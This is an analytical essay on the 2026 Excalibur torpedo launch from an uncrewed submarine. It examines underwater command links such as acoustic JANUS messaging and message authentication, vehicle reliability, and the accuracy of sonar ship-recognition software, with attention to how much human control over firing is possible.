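A Mk 48 torpedo can run with or without a guidance wire, a thin line that unwinds as the torpedo travels and keeps it connected to the submarine. Through it, the crew can receive data from the torpedo's sonar and send back a new course, for instance if they realise it is chasing the wrong ship. Britain's Spearfish does the same through an optical fibre, according to the Royal Navy.

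Without the wire, the Mk 48 follows the instructions it received before launch. It travels to its search area and listens for a target, or sends out sound pulses and listens for echoes. When it finds something that matches a target, it homes in, and if it misses, it can turn and attack again. A torpedo whose wire has snapped behaves in much the same way, and the crew can no longer control it.

Shephard's phrase "fire and control" could mean that Excalibur was able to steer the torpedo after launch, or equally that the vehicle's equipment only prepared and started it. Neither Naval Today nor Allison reports that the torpedo trailed a wire.

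Even with a wire, a torpedo launched from Excalibur would be connected to a computer rather than to a person on board, as it would be on a crewed submarine. A person ashore could use the wire only through a second link to the vehicle. A torpedo travelling at 40 knots covers more than a kilometre a minute, so if a message takes ten minutes to reach the vehicle, the torpedo may have finished its run before a correction arrives.

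The vehicle's software could also use the wire without human input, comparing the torpedo's sonar data with its own to direct the torpedo toward one of two ships. A human might have ordered the launch, but software would have chosen which ship the torpedo hit. A rule that covers only the release would not cover that choice, so navies that want to put wire-guided torpedoes on uncrewed vehicles will also need a rule for the minutes after launch.

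Excalibur launched a Mk 48 torpedo, but the sources disagree about which version. Shephard identifies it as the older Mod 4. Rafidiarimanda, relying on the naval news site Navy Lookout, identifies it as the Mod 7, which has a newer sonar. The British government's description of the weapon as a joint American and Australian development fits the Mod 7 better, because the Mod 4 predates the two countries' torpedo partnership. NAVSEA's *U.S. and Australian Navies Celebrate 20th Anniversary of Heavyweight Torpedo Armaments Cooperation* (2023) dates that partnership to 2003.

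The torpedo could also plausibly have been a Mod 4. The award-winning American test used two Mod 4s, and NAVSEA described it as the first launch of the type from a submarine in more than 20 years. NAVSEA hoped the result would let it consider issuing Mod 4s again. An old torpedo would have been a reasonable choice for a first attempt with an unfamiliar vehicle. Both versions can use a wire, so the disagreement over the version does not affect what we can learn about control from the trial.

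The British government called the shot a "live firing", a phrase that Ya Libnan's *UK and US make first-ever torpedo test from uncrewed vessel* (2026) repeats from a France 24 report. But the US Navy called the weapon an exercise torpedo, which means it carried recording and recovery equipment in place of a warhead. Rafidiarimanda calls the torpedo inert.

The descriptions are compatible, as they were for the American missile that officials called both live and inert. The British wording is more likely to mislead because many readers will imagine a torpedo with a warhead being fired at a ship.

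Torpedo trials often have a target. In one near the Isle of Skye, the crewed submarine HMS Talent fired upgraded Spearfish torpedoes at itself three times, after the navy had programmed them to pass it safely (Royal Navy, 2021). Such a trial tests whether a torpedo can find and follow a submarine. The published descriptions of Excalibur's launch mention nothing comparable, though the Mk 48's ability to home was not in doubt. None of the steps an uncrewed submarine would have to take before launching at a ship, starting with finding it, has been tested in public.

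### A first for two countries

The British government claimed only that neither Britain nor the United States had previously launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. The title of Trevithick (2026), *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K*, also limits the claim to these two countries. O'Sullivan incorrectly wrote that the Americans had already done the same.

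The Israeli company Elbit Systems had already launched torpedoes from its uncrewed boat, Seagull, so the Ya Libnan headline calling Excalibur's launch the first torpedo test ever from an "uncrewed vessel" is literally false. Seagull, however, stays on the surface, where it can use radio, and its torpedoes are much lighter than a Mk 48.

China appears to have launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine long before Britain did. In 2021 the South China Morning Post reported on a paper in which researchers at Harbin Engineering University described a 2010 test. By their account, an uncrewed submarine patrolling a preset route detected a dummy submarine with its sonar. Without human instruction, it identified the dummy as a target and hit it with an unarmed torpedo.

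If the account is accurate, this was a level 5 release against a physical target, sixteen years before the trial in Scotland. It is still weak evidence that China has a usable weapon, because recognising a dummy that you have put in the water yourself is far easier than recognising a hostile submarine among merchant ships and whales. But the Chinese test suggests that navies may not move up the levels of control one at a time. The Harbin researchers seem to have gone straight to the highest level, perhaps because it is so difficult to communicate with a submerged vehicle to authorise a launch.

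Rafidiarimanda also cites Ukraine's underwater attack on a Russian submarine as an earlier use of such vehicles in war. Ukraine used a one-way attack drone, which did not launch a torpedo.

The idea of arming these vehicles predates all of the launches. In 1997 the US Navy patented an *Unmanned undersea vehicle system for weapon deployment*, and in 1998 it patented a vehicle with a "keel-mounted payload deployment system". The second design carried its load at the keel, along the bottom of the hull, roughly where Excalibur carried the Mk 48. In the same period, the navy's undersea warfare centre in Newport, Rhode Island, worked on Manta, a concept for large uncrewed vehicles that would ride on the outside of a crewed submarine, then detach and take weapons closer to the enemy.

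An inventor can patent a vehicle without building it, so the patents do not show that anyone launched a torpedo. They do suggest that working out how to attach one was not what held navies back for nearly thirty years. A navy that already had crewed submarines had little reason to put a heavy torpedo on a vehicle that might break down or lose contact. Batteries and navigation have improved a great deal since the 1990s, but seawater still blocks radio signals.

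### Project Cutlass

The next stage, Project Cutlass, will use a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL. Anduril also makes the YFQ-44A jet. Rafidiarimanda calls the Dive-XL the little brother of the Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine that Anduril developed with Australia. The Australian government has decided to spend up to A$1.7 billion on the Ghost Shark.

Naval Today lists the subjects of Cutlass as "advanced payload integration data, command and control architectures, and tactical employment scenarios". The first continues work from Broadsword. The other two are new, and both involve the decision to fire. A command and control architecture sets out who may give the vehicle orders, how those orders reach it, and what it does when no order comes. A tactical scenario requires an imagined enemy, so the vehicle or its operators need a way to tell the enemy from everyone else.

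Cutlass could therefore be the first of these allied trials in which the choice between release on command and autonomous release matters in practice underwater. The two navies have not announced which they will test. If they choose release on command, it will be useful to learn how long an order takes to reach the submerged vehicle and how late the operator can still cancel it. If they plan for periods without contact, they will have to decide what the vehicle may do during those periods.

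Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, praised the launch as a step towards "true interchangeability", meaning that the allies could freely use each other's weapons and vehicles. The launch and the 2025 test from Australia suggest that an Australian operator could eventually control a British vehicle carrying an American torpedo. The three governments may have different rules about when software can select a target. Unless they agree in advance whose rules apply, the limits on the vehicle could change when one control centre hands it over to another.

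Naval Today gives no date for the first launch under Cutlass. In early October, Shephard described armed UUVs as only beginning to move from concept to operational use. In May 2026, the three countries announced a joint project to develop payloads for uncrewed submarines, and they expect deliveries to begin in 2027.

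## Getting a firing order, and the evidence for it, through seawater

Whatever the two navies choose for Project Cutlass, they will need a way to reach a vehicle underwater, and ordinary radio won't work. Salt makes seawater a good conductor of electricity, so a radio wave drives small currents in the water, which turn the wave's energy into heat. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a survey of underwater networks, gives seawater's conductivity as about 4 siemens per metre, a figure that can be used to calculate how fast a signal fades.

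Engineers measure the fading by skin depth, the distance over which a wave's strength falls to about 37 per cent. In seawater, the skin depth in metres is roughly 250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. At 1 megahertz, in the AM broadcast band, it is 25 centimetres, so after 3 metres the wave has about six millionths of its original strength. Wi-Fi and satellite links use much higher frequencies and fade over shorter distances. *Authentication of Underwater Assets* (Téglásy, Wengle and colleagues, 2022) cites a Wi-Fi test in which losses rose steeply beyond 15 centimetres.

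Lower radio frequencies go deeper into seawater. Navies use very low frequency (VLF) radio, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, to reach submarines a few tens of metres down. The skin depth at 20 kilohertz is only 1.8 metres, but huge transmitters on shore make up for much of the loss. From 1989 to 2004 the US Navy also ran a 76-hertz system in Wisconsin and Michigan, with a skin depth of almost 30 metres. Signals at such low frequencies carry very little information. VLF is impractical for speech, and the 76-hertz system could send only short codes. A submarine also has no room for a large enough transmitting antenna, so messages go only from the shore to the submarine. A navy could send a firing order by VLF, but it would need another link for the evidence.

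### The alternatives to radio

An acoustic link sends messages through the water as sound, in both directions and over many kilometres. Water absorbs high-pitched sound much faster than low-pitched sound. A 10-kilohertz tone loses about a fifth of its power per kilometre, and a 100-kilohertz tone loses more than 99.9 per cent. Long-range links must therefore use a narrow band of low frequencies, which carries few bits per second.

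*A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) gives a maximum acoustic range of about 20 km. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026) gives a maximum speed of roughly 10,000 symbols per second. A link can't normally achieve both. Téglásy and colleagues expect a typical modem, which turns data into sound and back, to carry around 1,000 bits per second over 5 km. Engineers have reached 33 km at 200 bits per second using frequencies below 400 hertz.

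Sound also bounces off the surface and the seabed, so each pulse arrives with a trail of echoes that changes as the waves move. A vehicle moving at 3 metres per second shifts the pitch of a signal by 0.2 per cent, about 200,000 times the shift that the same motion would cause in a radio signal. The receiver has to correct for this before it can decode the message.

Blue-green light carries much more data than sound, but only over short distances. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* reports more than 1 gigabit per second over 100 metres in ideal conditions, whereas *End-to-End Optical Propagation Modeling for Water-to-Air Channels* (2026) gives a few tens of metres as the usual limit in clear water. Téglásy and colleagues mention a commercial modem that offers 1 megabit per second at up to 15 metres in the sea. The modem's figures are probably the best guide to what an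 armed vehicle could achieve in a murky strait.

An optical fibre would solve the data problem, as it does for a torpedo that trails one. But the fibre's length would limit the vehicle's range, the fibre could snag or snap, and an operator would have to stay connected to the other end.

The vehicle can also come up and raise an antenna to reach a satellite. Radar and cameras can detect an antenna above the waves, and a radio transmission reveals where it came from. A submarine can reduce this risk by releasing a small buoy that waits before transmitting. One commercial type works from a depth of 150 metres, waits up to 99 hours, sends a recorded message of up to two minutes and then sinks. The submarine may be far away by then, but it can't receive an answer through the buoy.

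The figures below are rough, because they depend on the equipment and the water.

| Method | Range | Data rate | Delay | Risk of revealing the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Up to about 20 km, sometimes more | Tens to about 10,000 bits per second, falling with distance | 0.67 seconds per km | Low when receiving, high when sending for long |
| VLF radio | Thousands of km, but only tens of metres into the sea | A few hundred bits per second at most, to the vehicle only | Negligible | Low, though the vehicle must stay shallow or trail an antenna |
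| Blue-green light | A few metres to about 100 metres | Millions of bits per second or more | Negligible | Low, but another vehicle or station must be very close |
| Fibre | Length of the fibre | Very high | Negligible | Low for the vehicle |
| Antenna or buoy | Worldwide by satellite | Thousands of bits per second or more | A second or so in contact, perhaps hours between contacts | High at the surface |

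### How JANUS carries a message

For a long time, makers of acoustic modems used their own formats, and one company's modem generally couldn't communicate with another's. João Alves, a NATO scientist, called this "wild west communications underwater" in IEEE Spectrum's *Underwater Robots Learn a New Language, JANUS*. NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, Italy, spent ten years developing a common format called JANUS, which NATO approved as a standard in 2017.

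The basic JANUS message is 64 bits long. According to Téglásy and colleagues, the first 22 bits identify the version of the standard, some properties of the sender, the class of user (usually a country) and the type of message. The next 34 bits are free for the user's data. The last 8 are a checksum, a number the sender calculates from the other 56 bits so the receiver can detect damage.

*Towards Secure and Interoperable Underwater Acoustic Communications* (Hamilton, Barnett and colleagues, 2022) explains how these bits become sound. The modem may begin with three tones to wake a sleeping receiver. It then plays a fixed pattern of 32 short tones, which the receiver uses to find exactly where the message starts. For the message itself, the modem adds 8 closing bits to the 64 and turns each of the 72 into two, making 144. This doubling lets the receiver reconstruct the message even if noise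 ruins some tones.

Each of the 144 bits becomes a tone lasting about 6 milliseconds, at one pitch for a zero and another for a one. The modem uses a different pair of pitches for each bit, all between 9,440 and 13,600 hertz, so an echo that arrives during the next tone is usually at a pitch the receiver is no longer checking. The whole signal lasts just over a second, and the useful data rate is 80 bits per second.

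That is very slow even for an acoustic link. The designers wanted a simple signal that would survive noise and echoes, and they expected two modems to use it for first contact before agreeing on something faster. A sender can attach extra data, called cargo in the standard. *Authenticated Encryption for Janus-Based Acoustic Underwater Communication* (Petrović, Téglásy and Katsikas, 2022) puts the maximum cargo at ten minutes of sound, or 48,000 bits, which is 6 kilobytes and smaller than most photographs on a web page.

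### An order in seconds, the evidence in hours

Suppose an operator on a ship wants an uncrewed submarine 20 km away to attack a vessel it has been tracking. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so it covers the distance in about 13 seconds. An order of 256 bits has room for a target number, a position, an expiry time and some protection against forgery. Sending it at 80 bits per second adds about 3 seconds. Even with the opening JANUS message, the order arrives within 18 seconds.

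JANUS may not reach 20 km in practice. Petrović and colleagues give its range as 10 km, although Wikipedia's *Underwater acoustic communication* gives up to 28 km. Over a shorter distance, the order would arrive sooner.

Before sending a firing order, the operator should examine what the submarine heard. A minute of sound from one hydrophone takes up about one megabyte at 8,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample. Sending that recording back at 1,000 bits per second, a generous rate for 20 km, takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. In that time, a ship at 20 knots moves about 80 km. The submarine could hardly keep up, since Téglásy and colleagues use 3 metres per second, or about 6 knots, as an example top speed for an underwater vehicle. At the JANUS rate, sending the recording would take nearly 28 hours.

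The recording in this example has more than 31,000 times as many bits as the order, so an order can get through far more easily than the evidence a human needs to judge it.

The vehicle may not need to send the raw recording. It could send a processed display, which is what sonar operators on crewed submarines mostly look at. A picture of 200 by 200 points in 16 shades, showing which frequencies were loud at which times, takes 160,000 bits. At 1,000 bits per second, it would arrive in under three minutes, during which the ship would move less than 2 km. An experienced operator could learn a good deal from such a picture, including the rhythm of the propeller.

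This is a good objection, and it means that compression matters more than a somewhat faster modem. But the vehicle's software would choose which minute of sound to send and which contact to display. If it mistook two ships close together for one, the picture might not show the mistake. Compression can also go much further. "Troopship, 92 per cent" would fit into a single JANUS message as a code, and the operator could approve the attack within a minute. That would be level 3 control, but the operator would have nothing to check the software's recommendation against. A navy that promises a human decision should therefore specify the minimum evidence that person must see.

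Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, modelled how a future crewed submarine might manage several underwater vehicles. They assume that attacks will still need a human who continuously supervises or controls the vehicle, and they expect long-range messages to be occasional status updates. Both assumptions can hold only if the operator is close to the vehicle. Over 2 km, sound takes 1.3 seconds and modems can use higher frequencies, which carry data faster. But the navy would then have to bring a crewed submarine within a few kilometres of the fighting, and keeping crews away from the fighting is one of the main reasons for building uncrewed vehicles.

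Some engineers want to split the traffic instead, using long-range acoustic links for command and optical links for bulk data. Florida Atlantic University and the Swiss company Hydromea won $1 million through AUKUS to combine the two (Marine Technology News' *Hydromea, FAU Receive AUKUS Grant* (2026)). George Sklivanitis, who leads the work, says present systems "typically force operators to choose between range and speed" (Marine Technology News' *FAU Receives Grant to Transform Underwater Robotic Communication* (2026)). An optical link running at 1 megabit per second would transfer the one-megabyte recording in 8 seconds, but another vehicle would have to come within metres to collect it, then carry it to someone with a faster link. That is a sensible way to retrieve data from a seabed sensor but poorly suited to judging a moving ship.

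### What a secure order needs

An order that arrives in 18 seconds is useful only if the vehicle can tell it from a forgery. JANUS has no built-in way to do this. Its checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone can calculate a valid checksum for a forged order. Casari et al. (2023) warn that a common standard may make attacks more likely, and that the limited computing power of underwater equipment discourages people from adding encryption.

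The usual remedy is a secret key that both sides hold. The sender combines the key with the message to calculate a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the tags match, the message came from somebody with the key and nobody has altered it. Tags on land are generally at least 96 bits long. Hamilton and colleagues used 32 bits in their sea trial, reasoning that such a slow link gives an attacker few chances to guess. That is reasonable for routine messages, but for a firing order the longer tag would add only 0.8 seconds, which seems well worth the added security.

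Their trial took place off Sesimbra, Portugal, in September 2021, with two buoys about 1 km apart and a Wave Glider, a surface craft propelled by waves. The devices were at most 3 km apart. The researchers loaded a shared 256-bit key beforehand and encrypted JANUS cargo of up to 60 bytes, about 6 seconds of sound. Each message needed 48 bits of security data, which took 0.6 seconds to send.

Hamilton and colleagues report that the encryption worked, but they had not yet analysed how well it would resist an attacker, and they give no figure for how many messages arrived. Their equipment moved at no more than 0.57 metres per second, and a faster vehicle 20 km away would be a much harder test.

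Encryption is harder when the whole message must fit into the 34 free bits of a basic JANUS signal. The most common cipher, AES, works on blocks of 128 bits, so most of the transmission would be padding. British government scientists designed an alternative called Venilia, which uses 8 bits to select one of 256 messages agreed in advance and the other 26 for addresses and checks. One of those messages could be "Cancel the attack", but a target's position would not fit. Hamilton and colleagues caution that an eavesdropper could still notice Venilia messages and draw conclusions from them.

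A tag does not stop an enemy from recording a genuine order and replaying it later. To prevent this, each order needs a number or a time that the vehicle will accept only once. Téglásy and colleagues designed such a scheme for vehicles that work around offshore oil and gas installations. One device sends the time in milliseconds, encrypted with a shared key. The other rejects the message if its time is too old or has already appeared, and otherwise replies with its own encrypted time. The first device can also use the two times to estimate how far the sound travelled, and it rejects the reply if that distance is implausible.

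The researchers tested this in a harbour in Trondheim, Norway. Two modems identified each other and calculated the same temporary key for later messages, and the security steps added less than 3 seconds. The trial showed that the exchange works in seawater, but the modems hung from the surface, so it did not show that the exchange works between moving vehicles.

A timestamp in the message also lets the vehicle discard an expired order, provided its clock is accurate enough. A clock that is wrong by one part in 10,000 drifts by more than four minutes in a month, which is a serious error if orders expire after a minute but a minor one if they expire after an hour. A valid timestamp also shows only that the order is recent, and the operator may have based it on a sonar picture from two hours ago.

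The vehicle has to carry its keys, and an enemy may capture it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea and returned it some days later. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that if one shared key leaks, the whole network stops being secure. Téglásy and colleagues criticise Venilia because every participant uses the same key.

Giving each vehicle a different key would limit the damage from a captured vehicle, and digital signatures would limit it further. The command centre would sign orders with a private key, and the vehicles would carry only a public key for checking them, so a captured vehicle would not help an enemy forge orders to the rest of the fleet. A common type of signature is 512 bits long and would take 6.4 seconds to send at the JANUS rate. Téglásy and colleagues avoid public keys because distributing them takes extra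 messages and infrastructure. That is a strong argument when vehicles from many companies meet at sea, but a navy could load its own public key in port.

In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a study for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) also recommend signatures. They would compress, sign and encrypt each message in both directions, with compression before encryption because encrypted data look random and don't compress. They also propose a shared record of messages that would show when one was missing.

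Pelekanakis, Yıldırım and colleagues have instead tried to avoid preloading keys. Two devices in the sea can measure the same pattern of echoes between them, while a listener elsewhere measures a different one. *Physical Layer Security against an Informed Eavesdropper in Underwater Acoustic Channels* describes their later attempt to derive a shared key from 897 test signals that two underwater devices exchanged in a 2018 sea trial. The method works only if the pattern stays the same while signals cross in both directions, which takes 27 seconds over 20 km, so it probably suits short distances better. It also requires the vehicle to transmit.

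### Silence, replies and stealth

If the operator sends an order and hears nothing, the order may not have arrived, or the vehicle's reply may have been lost. The vehicle may also have rejected the order, be keeping quiet to avoid detection, or be wrecked. Basic JANUS has no acknowledgements, so its users have to add their own.

Even with acknowledgements, much of the doubt remains. If each message has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, the order and the reply both get through 64 per cent of the time. The operator hears nothing the other 36 per cent of the time, which includes the 16 per cent when the vehicle receives the order but its reply is lost. Computer scientists call this difficulty the two generals problem, and have proved that no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

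Uncertainty about whether the message will arrive is tolerable for an order to fire, because a vehicle set to release on command does nothing until the order reaches it. A lost recall is more dangerous, because the vehicle will attack even if the operator has learned that the target is a hospital ship. Sending the recall three times would raise its chance of arriving above 99 per cent if the failures were independent, but often they aren't. For example, a vehicle behind an underwater ridge would miss all three messages.

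A navy could instead require a second short message just before launch, so that a lost message would stop the attack rather than allow it. One of Venilia's 256 codes would be enough. This would make the weapon less dependable, because heavy noise at the wrong moment would also stop a justified attack, but it would be safer wherever civilian ships are nearby. The orders given to the vehicle before departure determine what else it may do when cut off.

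A reply also reveals the vehicle's presence. Sound from a modem spreads in many directions, and an enemy with hydrophones in two places can estimate where it came from. A one-second acknowledgement is a modest risk, but sending a sonar recording for 2.2 hours would be close to running a beacon. The vehicle makes no sound when it receives an order, so stealth, like the data rate, favours sending orders over returning evidence. A commander worried about losing the vehicle will be tempted to have it send as little as possible.

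Phorcys, another British design, is meant to reduce the risk. It spreads each message over many short pulses, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A receiver with the key can pick out the pattern, but to anyone else the signal resembles background noise. Hiding the message this way slows transmission, and users can choose the balance between data rate and resilience.

Development of Phorcys began in 2018. Modems from L3Harris and Sonardyne used it to communicate with each other at a 2023 exercise in Jervis Bay, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). The department said the makers still had to improve its resistance to noise, interference and the effects of motion. Popoto Modem's *About Phorcys* now documents it as a feature of a commercial modem. In field experiments, Casari et al. have instead tried disguising signals as the sounds of sea life. No published trial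 of either method gives the distance at which a navy's hydrophones would detect the vehicle.

### Which limits could change

Engineers can't make seawater less conductive or sound travel much faster through it, so radio will still fade within metres at useful frequencies, and an acoustic message will always take about 13 seconds to travel 20 km. Absorption also limits how much data sound can carry over a given distance, but JANUS, at 80 bits per second, runs far below that limit because its designers chose reliability. The missing acknowledgements and security are engineering choices too, and the trials in Portugal and Norway suggest that adding them would delay a message by seconds.

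Relays can partly solve the distance problem. With a relay every kilometre, each link could use higher frequencies and perhaps reach 10,000 bits per second. The one-megabyte recording would then take about 13 minutes to send, if neighbouring relays did not interfere with one another. A ship at 20 knots would still move 8 km in that time.

The US Navy has worked on such networks since the 1990s. Its Seaweb programme linked seabed sensors, submarines and uncrewed vehicles through acoustic relays and surface gateways. Strachan (2026), in *Forward…from the Seaweb*, counts about fifty experiments at sea, in water up to 300 metres deep. In February 2026 the navy asked companies for a successor, NEREUS, that would add networking to existing acoustic equipment. Strachan thinks such a network could eventually pass target data to armed vehicles, but points out that, besides relays to forward messages,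 this would require accurate timing, a way to combine reports from different sensors, positive identification and somebody with authority to order an attack.

Newer equipment is making parts of the network easier to build. In July 2026, Australia's Rock Lobster acoustic relay operated alongside US Navy equipment and an uncrewed surface boat off Hawaii. The only account comes from L3Harris, published in Seapower as *L3Harris’ “Rock Lobster” Acoustic Communications System Advances AUKUS Undersea Warfare Capabilities* (2026), and it doesn't give the range, data rate or share of messages delivered.

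Laursen (2026), in *Comms and Control*, describes a seabed station from the British companies ecoSUB and Sonardyne that sleeps until an acoustic signal or a preset trigger wakes it. It then releases a small unarmed underwater vehicle and sends it position updates at ranges of up to 600 metres. The companies demonstrated the idea in June 2026. If the station held a weapon instead, a navy would face the same choice between a signal and a preset trigger, and the hardware could support both.

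Other researchers are looking for new ways to get messages out of the water. *Empirical characterization of the Translational acoustic-RF communication channel* (2026) measured a link in which sound from below makes the surface vibrate and a radar above reads the vibrations. *A dual bistatic optical forward transceiver configuration* (2025) uses optical fibres on the seabed to pick up acoustic messages and locate the sender. Either could help a vehicle send evidence without surfacing, but neither carries orders to the vehicle. The 2025 paper acknowledges that messages to the fibre would need encryption and proof of the sender. An enemy with a cable nearby might also use it to listen for the vehicle.

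Results from one place may not hold in another, because a harbour, a fjord and a deep ocean produce different echoes. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) offers engineers a shared collection of acoustic conditions for testing their designs, which should make claims about speed and reliability easier to compare. The library will not help them get relays into a strait that an enemy controls, or keep them there once the enemy starts looking for them.

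## Reliability without a crew: the Orca programme and target recognition by sonar

An uncrewed submarine that spends weeks out of contact has to keep running without repairs, and its launcher has to work. If it is also to fire without a further order, its software has to recognise the right ship. A navy could solve one of these problems without solving the other, because a vehicle that never breaks down may still mistake a freighter for a warship. Engineers learn about breakdowns by running the vehicle for a long time, and about recognition by testing the software on many different ships.

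### Orca

Orca, which Boeing builds for the US Navy, shows how hard it is to finish even the vehicle. It is a diesel-electric submarine 51 feet (15.5 metres) long, and an optional payload section adds 34 feet. According to a December 2023 Congressional Research Service report cited in Lundquist's *Unmanned Underwater Systems = Force Multiplier*, the Navy wants Orca to lay mines covertly, including a type that launches its own torpedo. In that role Orca would carry the weapon to its position and leave, so it would not have to recognise a target itself.

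Boeing based Orca on Echo Voyager, a vehicle it had already built. The Navy ordered five in 2019 and expected all of them by the end of 2022. In September 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the programme was at least $242 million, or 64 per cent, over its original cost estimate and at least three years late. The GAO criticised the Navy for not requiring Boeing to show it was ready to build the vehicles before starting.

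The Navy added a test vehicle, which entered the water in California in spring 2023, and accepted it that December. In July 2024 Lundquist wrote that the other five were still under construction. The Navy said it would apply lessons from the test vehicle to them, but did not say in that statement what had gone wrong. Snakehead, a smaller American design, was christened in September 2022 and was on hold by the time Lundquist wrote.

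Cost overruns and late deliveries are poor evidence of how often a finished Orca would break down. But they delay better evidence, because the Navy needs the vehicles before it can accumulate months at sea with them.

### Weeks without a mechanic

A diesel-electric submarine runs on batteries when submerged and needs air to run the engine that recharges them. Each recharge depends on an air intake that opens and reseals, an engine that starts, and electronics that keep the batteries from overheating. On a crewed submarine, somebody may notice a pump that sounds wrong and replace a part before it fails. An uncrewed vehicle can only switch to a spare that is already connected, manage without the part, or return to base.

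A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose faults serious enough to end the patrol occur at a constant average rate of one per 1,000 hours. The chance of completing 30 days, or 720 hours, is then e<sup>−0.72</sup>, about 49 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would require an average of about 6,800 hours between such faults, which is more than nine months.

To be 95 per cent confident of reaching that average, a navy would need about 20,500 hours of running without a fault of this kind. One test vehicle would take more than two years to run that long, whereas five running at once would take less than six months. Late deliveries matter for reliability partly because they leave fewer vehicles to test at the same time.

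The launcher's reliability is harder to ensure than the engine's, because the launcher may sit idle in salt water for a month and then have to work once. The vehicle can check that a circuit is complete or that a latch's sensor reads closed, but no check tests everything that a real launch involves.

A crew does not always find such faults either. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, the Argentine submarine San Luis attacked British warships without sinking any. One of its torpedoes never left the tube. After the war, German and Dutch engineers found that a technician had reversed the power connections between the torpedoes and the submarine. This made the torpedoes' gyroscopes spin backwards, so the torpedoes could not hold their course. The crew also had a broken fire-control computer and could not fix the weapons at sea.

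The crew of San Luis knew that a torpedo was stuck and could take the submarine home for repairs. An uncrewed vehicle would need a sensor to detect a weapon caught halfway out of its holder, and instructions for what to do next. Excalibur's trial included one published launch after a short stay on a test range, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a launcher would still work after a month at sea.

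### How software recognises a ship by its sound

Submarines mostly listen, because sending out sonar pulses would reveal where they are. Ships are easy to hear because of their engines, propellers and vibrating hulls. Each ship has its own sound profile, according to *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (2026).

Software usually turns a recording into a plot of pitch against time, where machinery running at a steady speed appears as thin lines. A method called LOFAR removes the broad background noise so that these lines stand out. Another, DEMON, measures how the propeller makes the hiss of the water grow louder and quieter. For example, a four-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces eight pulses a second. A neural network then learns from labelled recordings which combinations of lines and rhythms belong to which type of ship.

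Rain, waves and other ships can drown out the faint lines in the picture, and echoes can partly cancel the direct sound at some pitches. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Ding and Jiang, 2026) imitates this by adding an echo that arrives 4 milliseconds after the direct sound, at 60 per cent of its strength. Such an echo removes more than half the strength of a line at 125 hertz and strengthens one at 250 hertz, so the same ship gives the software a different pattern.

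The ship's lines also move when it changes speed, and its motion towards or away from the listener shifts them further. At 20 knots that further shift is about 0.7 per cent, or 2 hertz for a line at 300 hertz.

An enemy may also deceive the sonar. During the Falklands War, one of San Luis's torpedoes apparently hit a noise-making decoy that the frigate HMS Arrow was towing. A decoy could also fool recognition software that matches sounds against a library, by reproducing the sound of a target.

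### Why 99 per cent accuracy can mean 60

Published accuracy figures range from below 50 per cent to above 99, largely because researchers test in different ways. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted a network trained on 300,000 hours of human speech and achieved more than 99 per cent accuracy on two standard collections of recordings, DeepShip and ShipsEar. DeepShip has 47 hours of recordings of 265 vessels of four types, made off western Canada. ShipsEar has less than three hours, recorded off the coast of Spain. Huang and colleagues cut the recordings into five-second clips and divided the clips between training and testing, but they do not report keeping all of a vessel's clips in the same set.

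A network can get the answer right by remembering a particular ship. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) trained one type of network on DeepShip in two ways. The network was right 71 per cent of the time when the same vessel could appear in both training and testing, and 59 per cent when no vessel could appear in both. On another collection, the same change cut accuracy from 89 per cent to 42 per cent.

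Hashemi and colleagues then built a much larger collection, with 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 vessels. Their best network classified each recording as a tug, a tanker, a cargo ship, a passenger ship or no ship. It was right 66.5 per cent of the time for vessels that were not in its training data. Even this test was easier than identifying ships in a busy strait, because every ship was within two kilometres of the hydrophone and the researchers left out recordings with two ships close by.

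More data improves accuracy only slowly. Doubling the number of vessels raised it by about 2.5 percentage points, and doubling the hours of sound raised it by about 1. If the trend for vessels continued, reaching 95 per cent would take recordings of more than six million vessels, and the world has only about 100,000 merchant ships of any size. Better networks will probably improve accuracy more than longer recordings will.

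The finding also bears on a doubt raised by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*. A South Korean anti-tank missile was trained to recognise targets from just over 800,000 images, which would make less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that this is enough. The doubt is reasonable, but duration is a weak measure, because ten hours showing hundreds of vehicles in all weathers may be better training data than a hundred hours of the same few.

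Recordings of warships are especially scarce. In *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the largest public collection so far, 3,834 of about 1.12 million labelled clips are of military vessels, or roughly one in 290. The labels come from the identities that ships off Canada broadcast by radio, and an enemy warship on operations would be unlikely to do so. Navies have secret recordings, so they can presumably do better than these public results. But a navy may have only a few recordings of a new enemy ship, or only recordings made in peacetime at ordinary speeds.

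### Unfamiliar waters and unfamiliar ships

An uncrewed submarine may have to work far from where its training data was recorded. To test whether networks can cope with such a change, Huang and colleagues trained them on the Canadian recordings and tried them on recordings of Spanish passenger ships. Older designs got between 53 and 70 per cent right. The network adapted from speech got 80 per cent on five-second clips and 97 per cent on full recordings. The improvement is large, but there were only 30 full recordings, all from one class of ship.

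Hu and colleagues also trained a network on recordings from Canada and tested it on recordings from Spain, using several types of ship. The basic network identified 46.9 per cent correctly, and a version that adapted to the new conditions identified 74.8 per cent. They also included background noise and types of ship that the network had never learned, both of which it was supposed to reject. Rejection matters a great deal for a weapon, because software that can only choose among known types will label every unfamiliar vessel as one of them. On a score that combines naming known ships with rejecting everything else, the adaptive system reached about 57 out of 100, roughly equivalent to succeeding 57 per cent of the time at each task.

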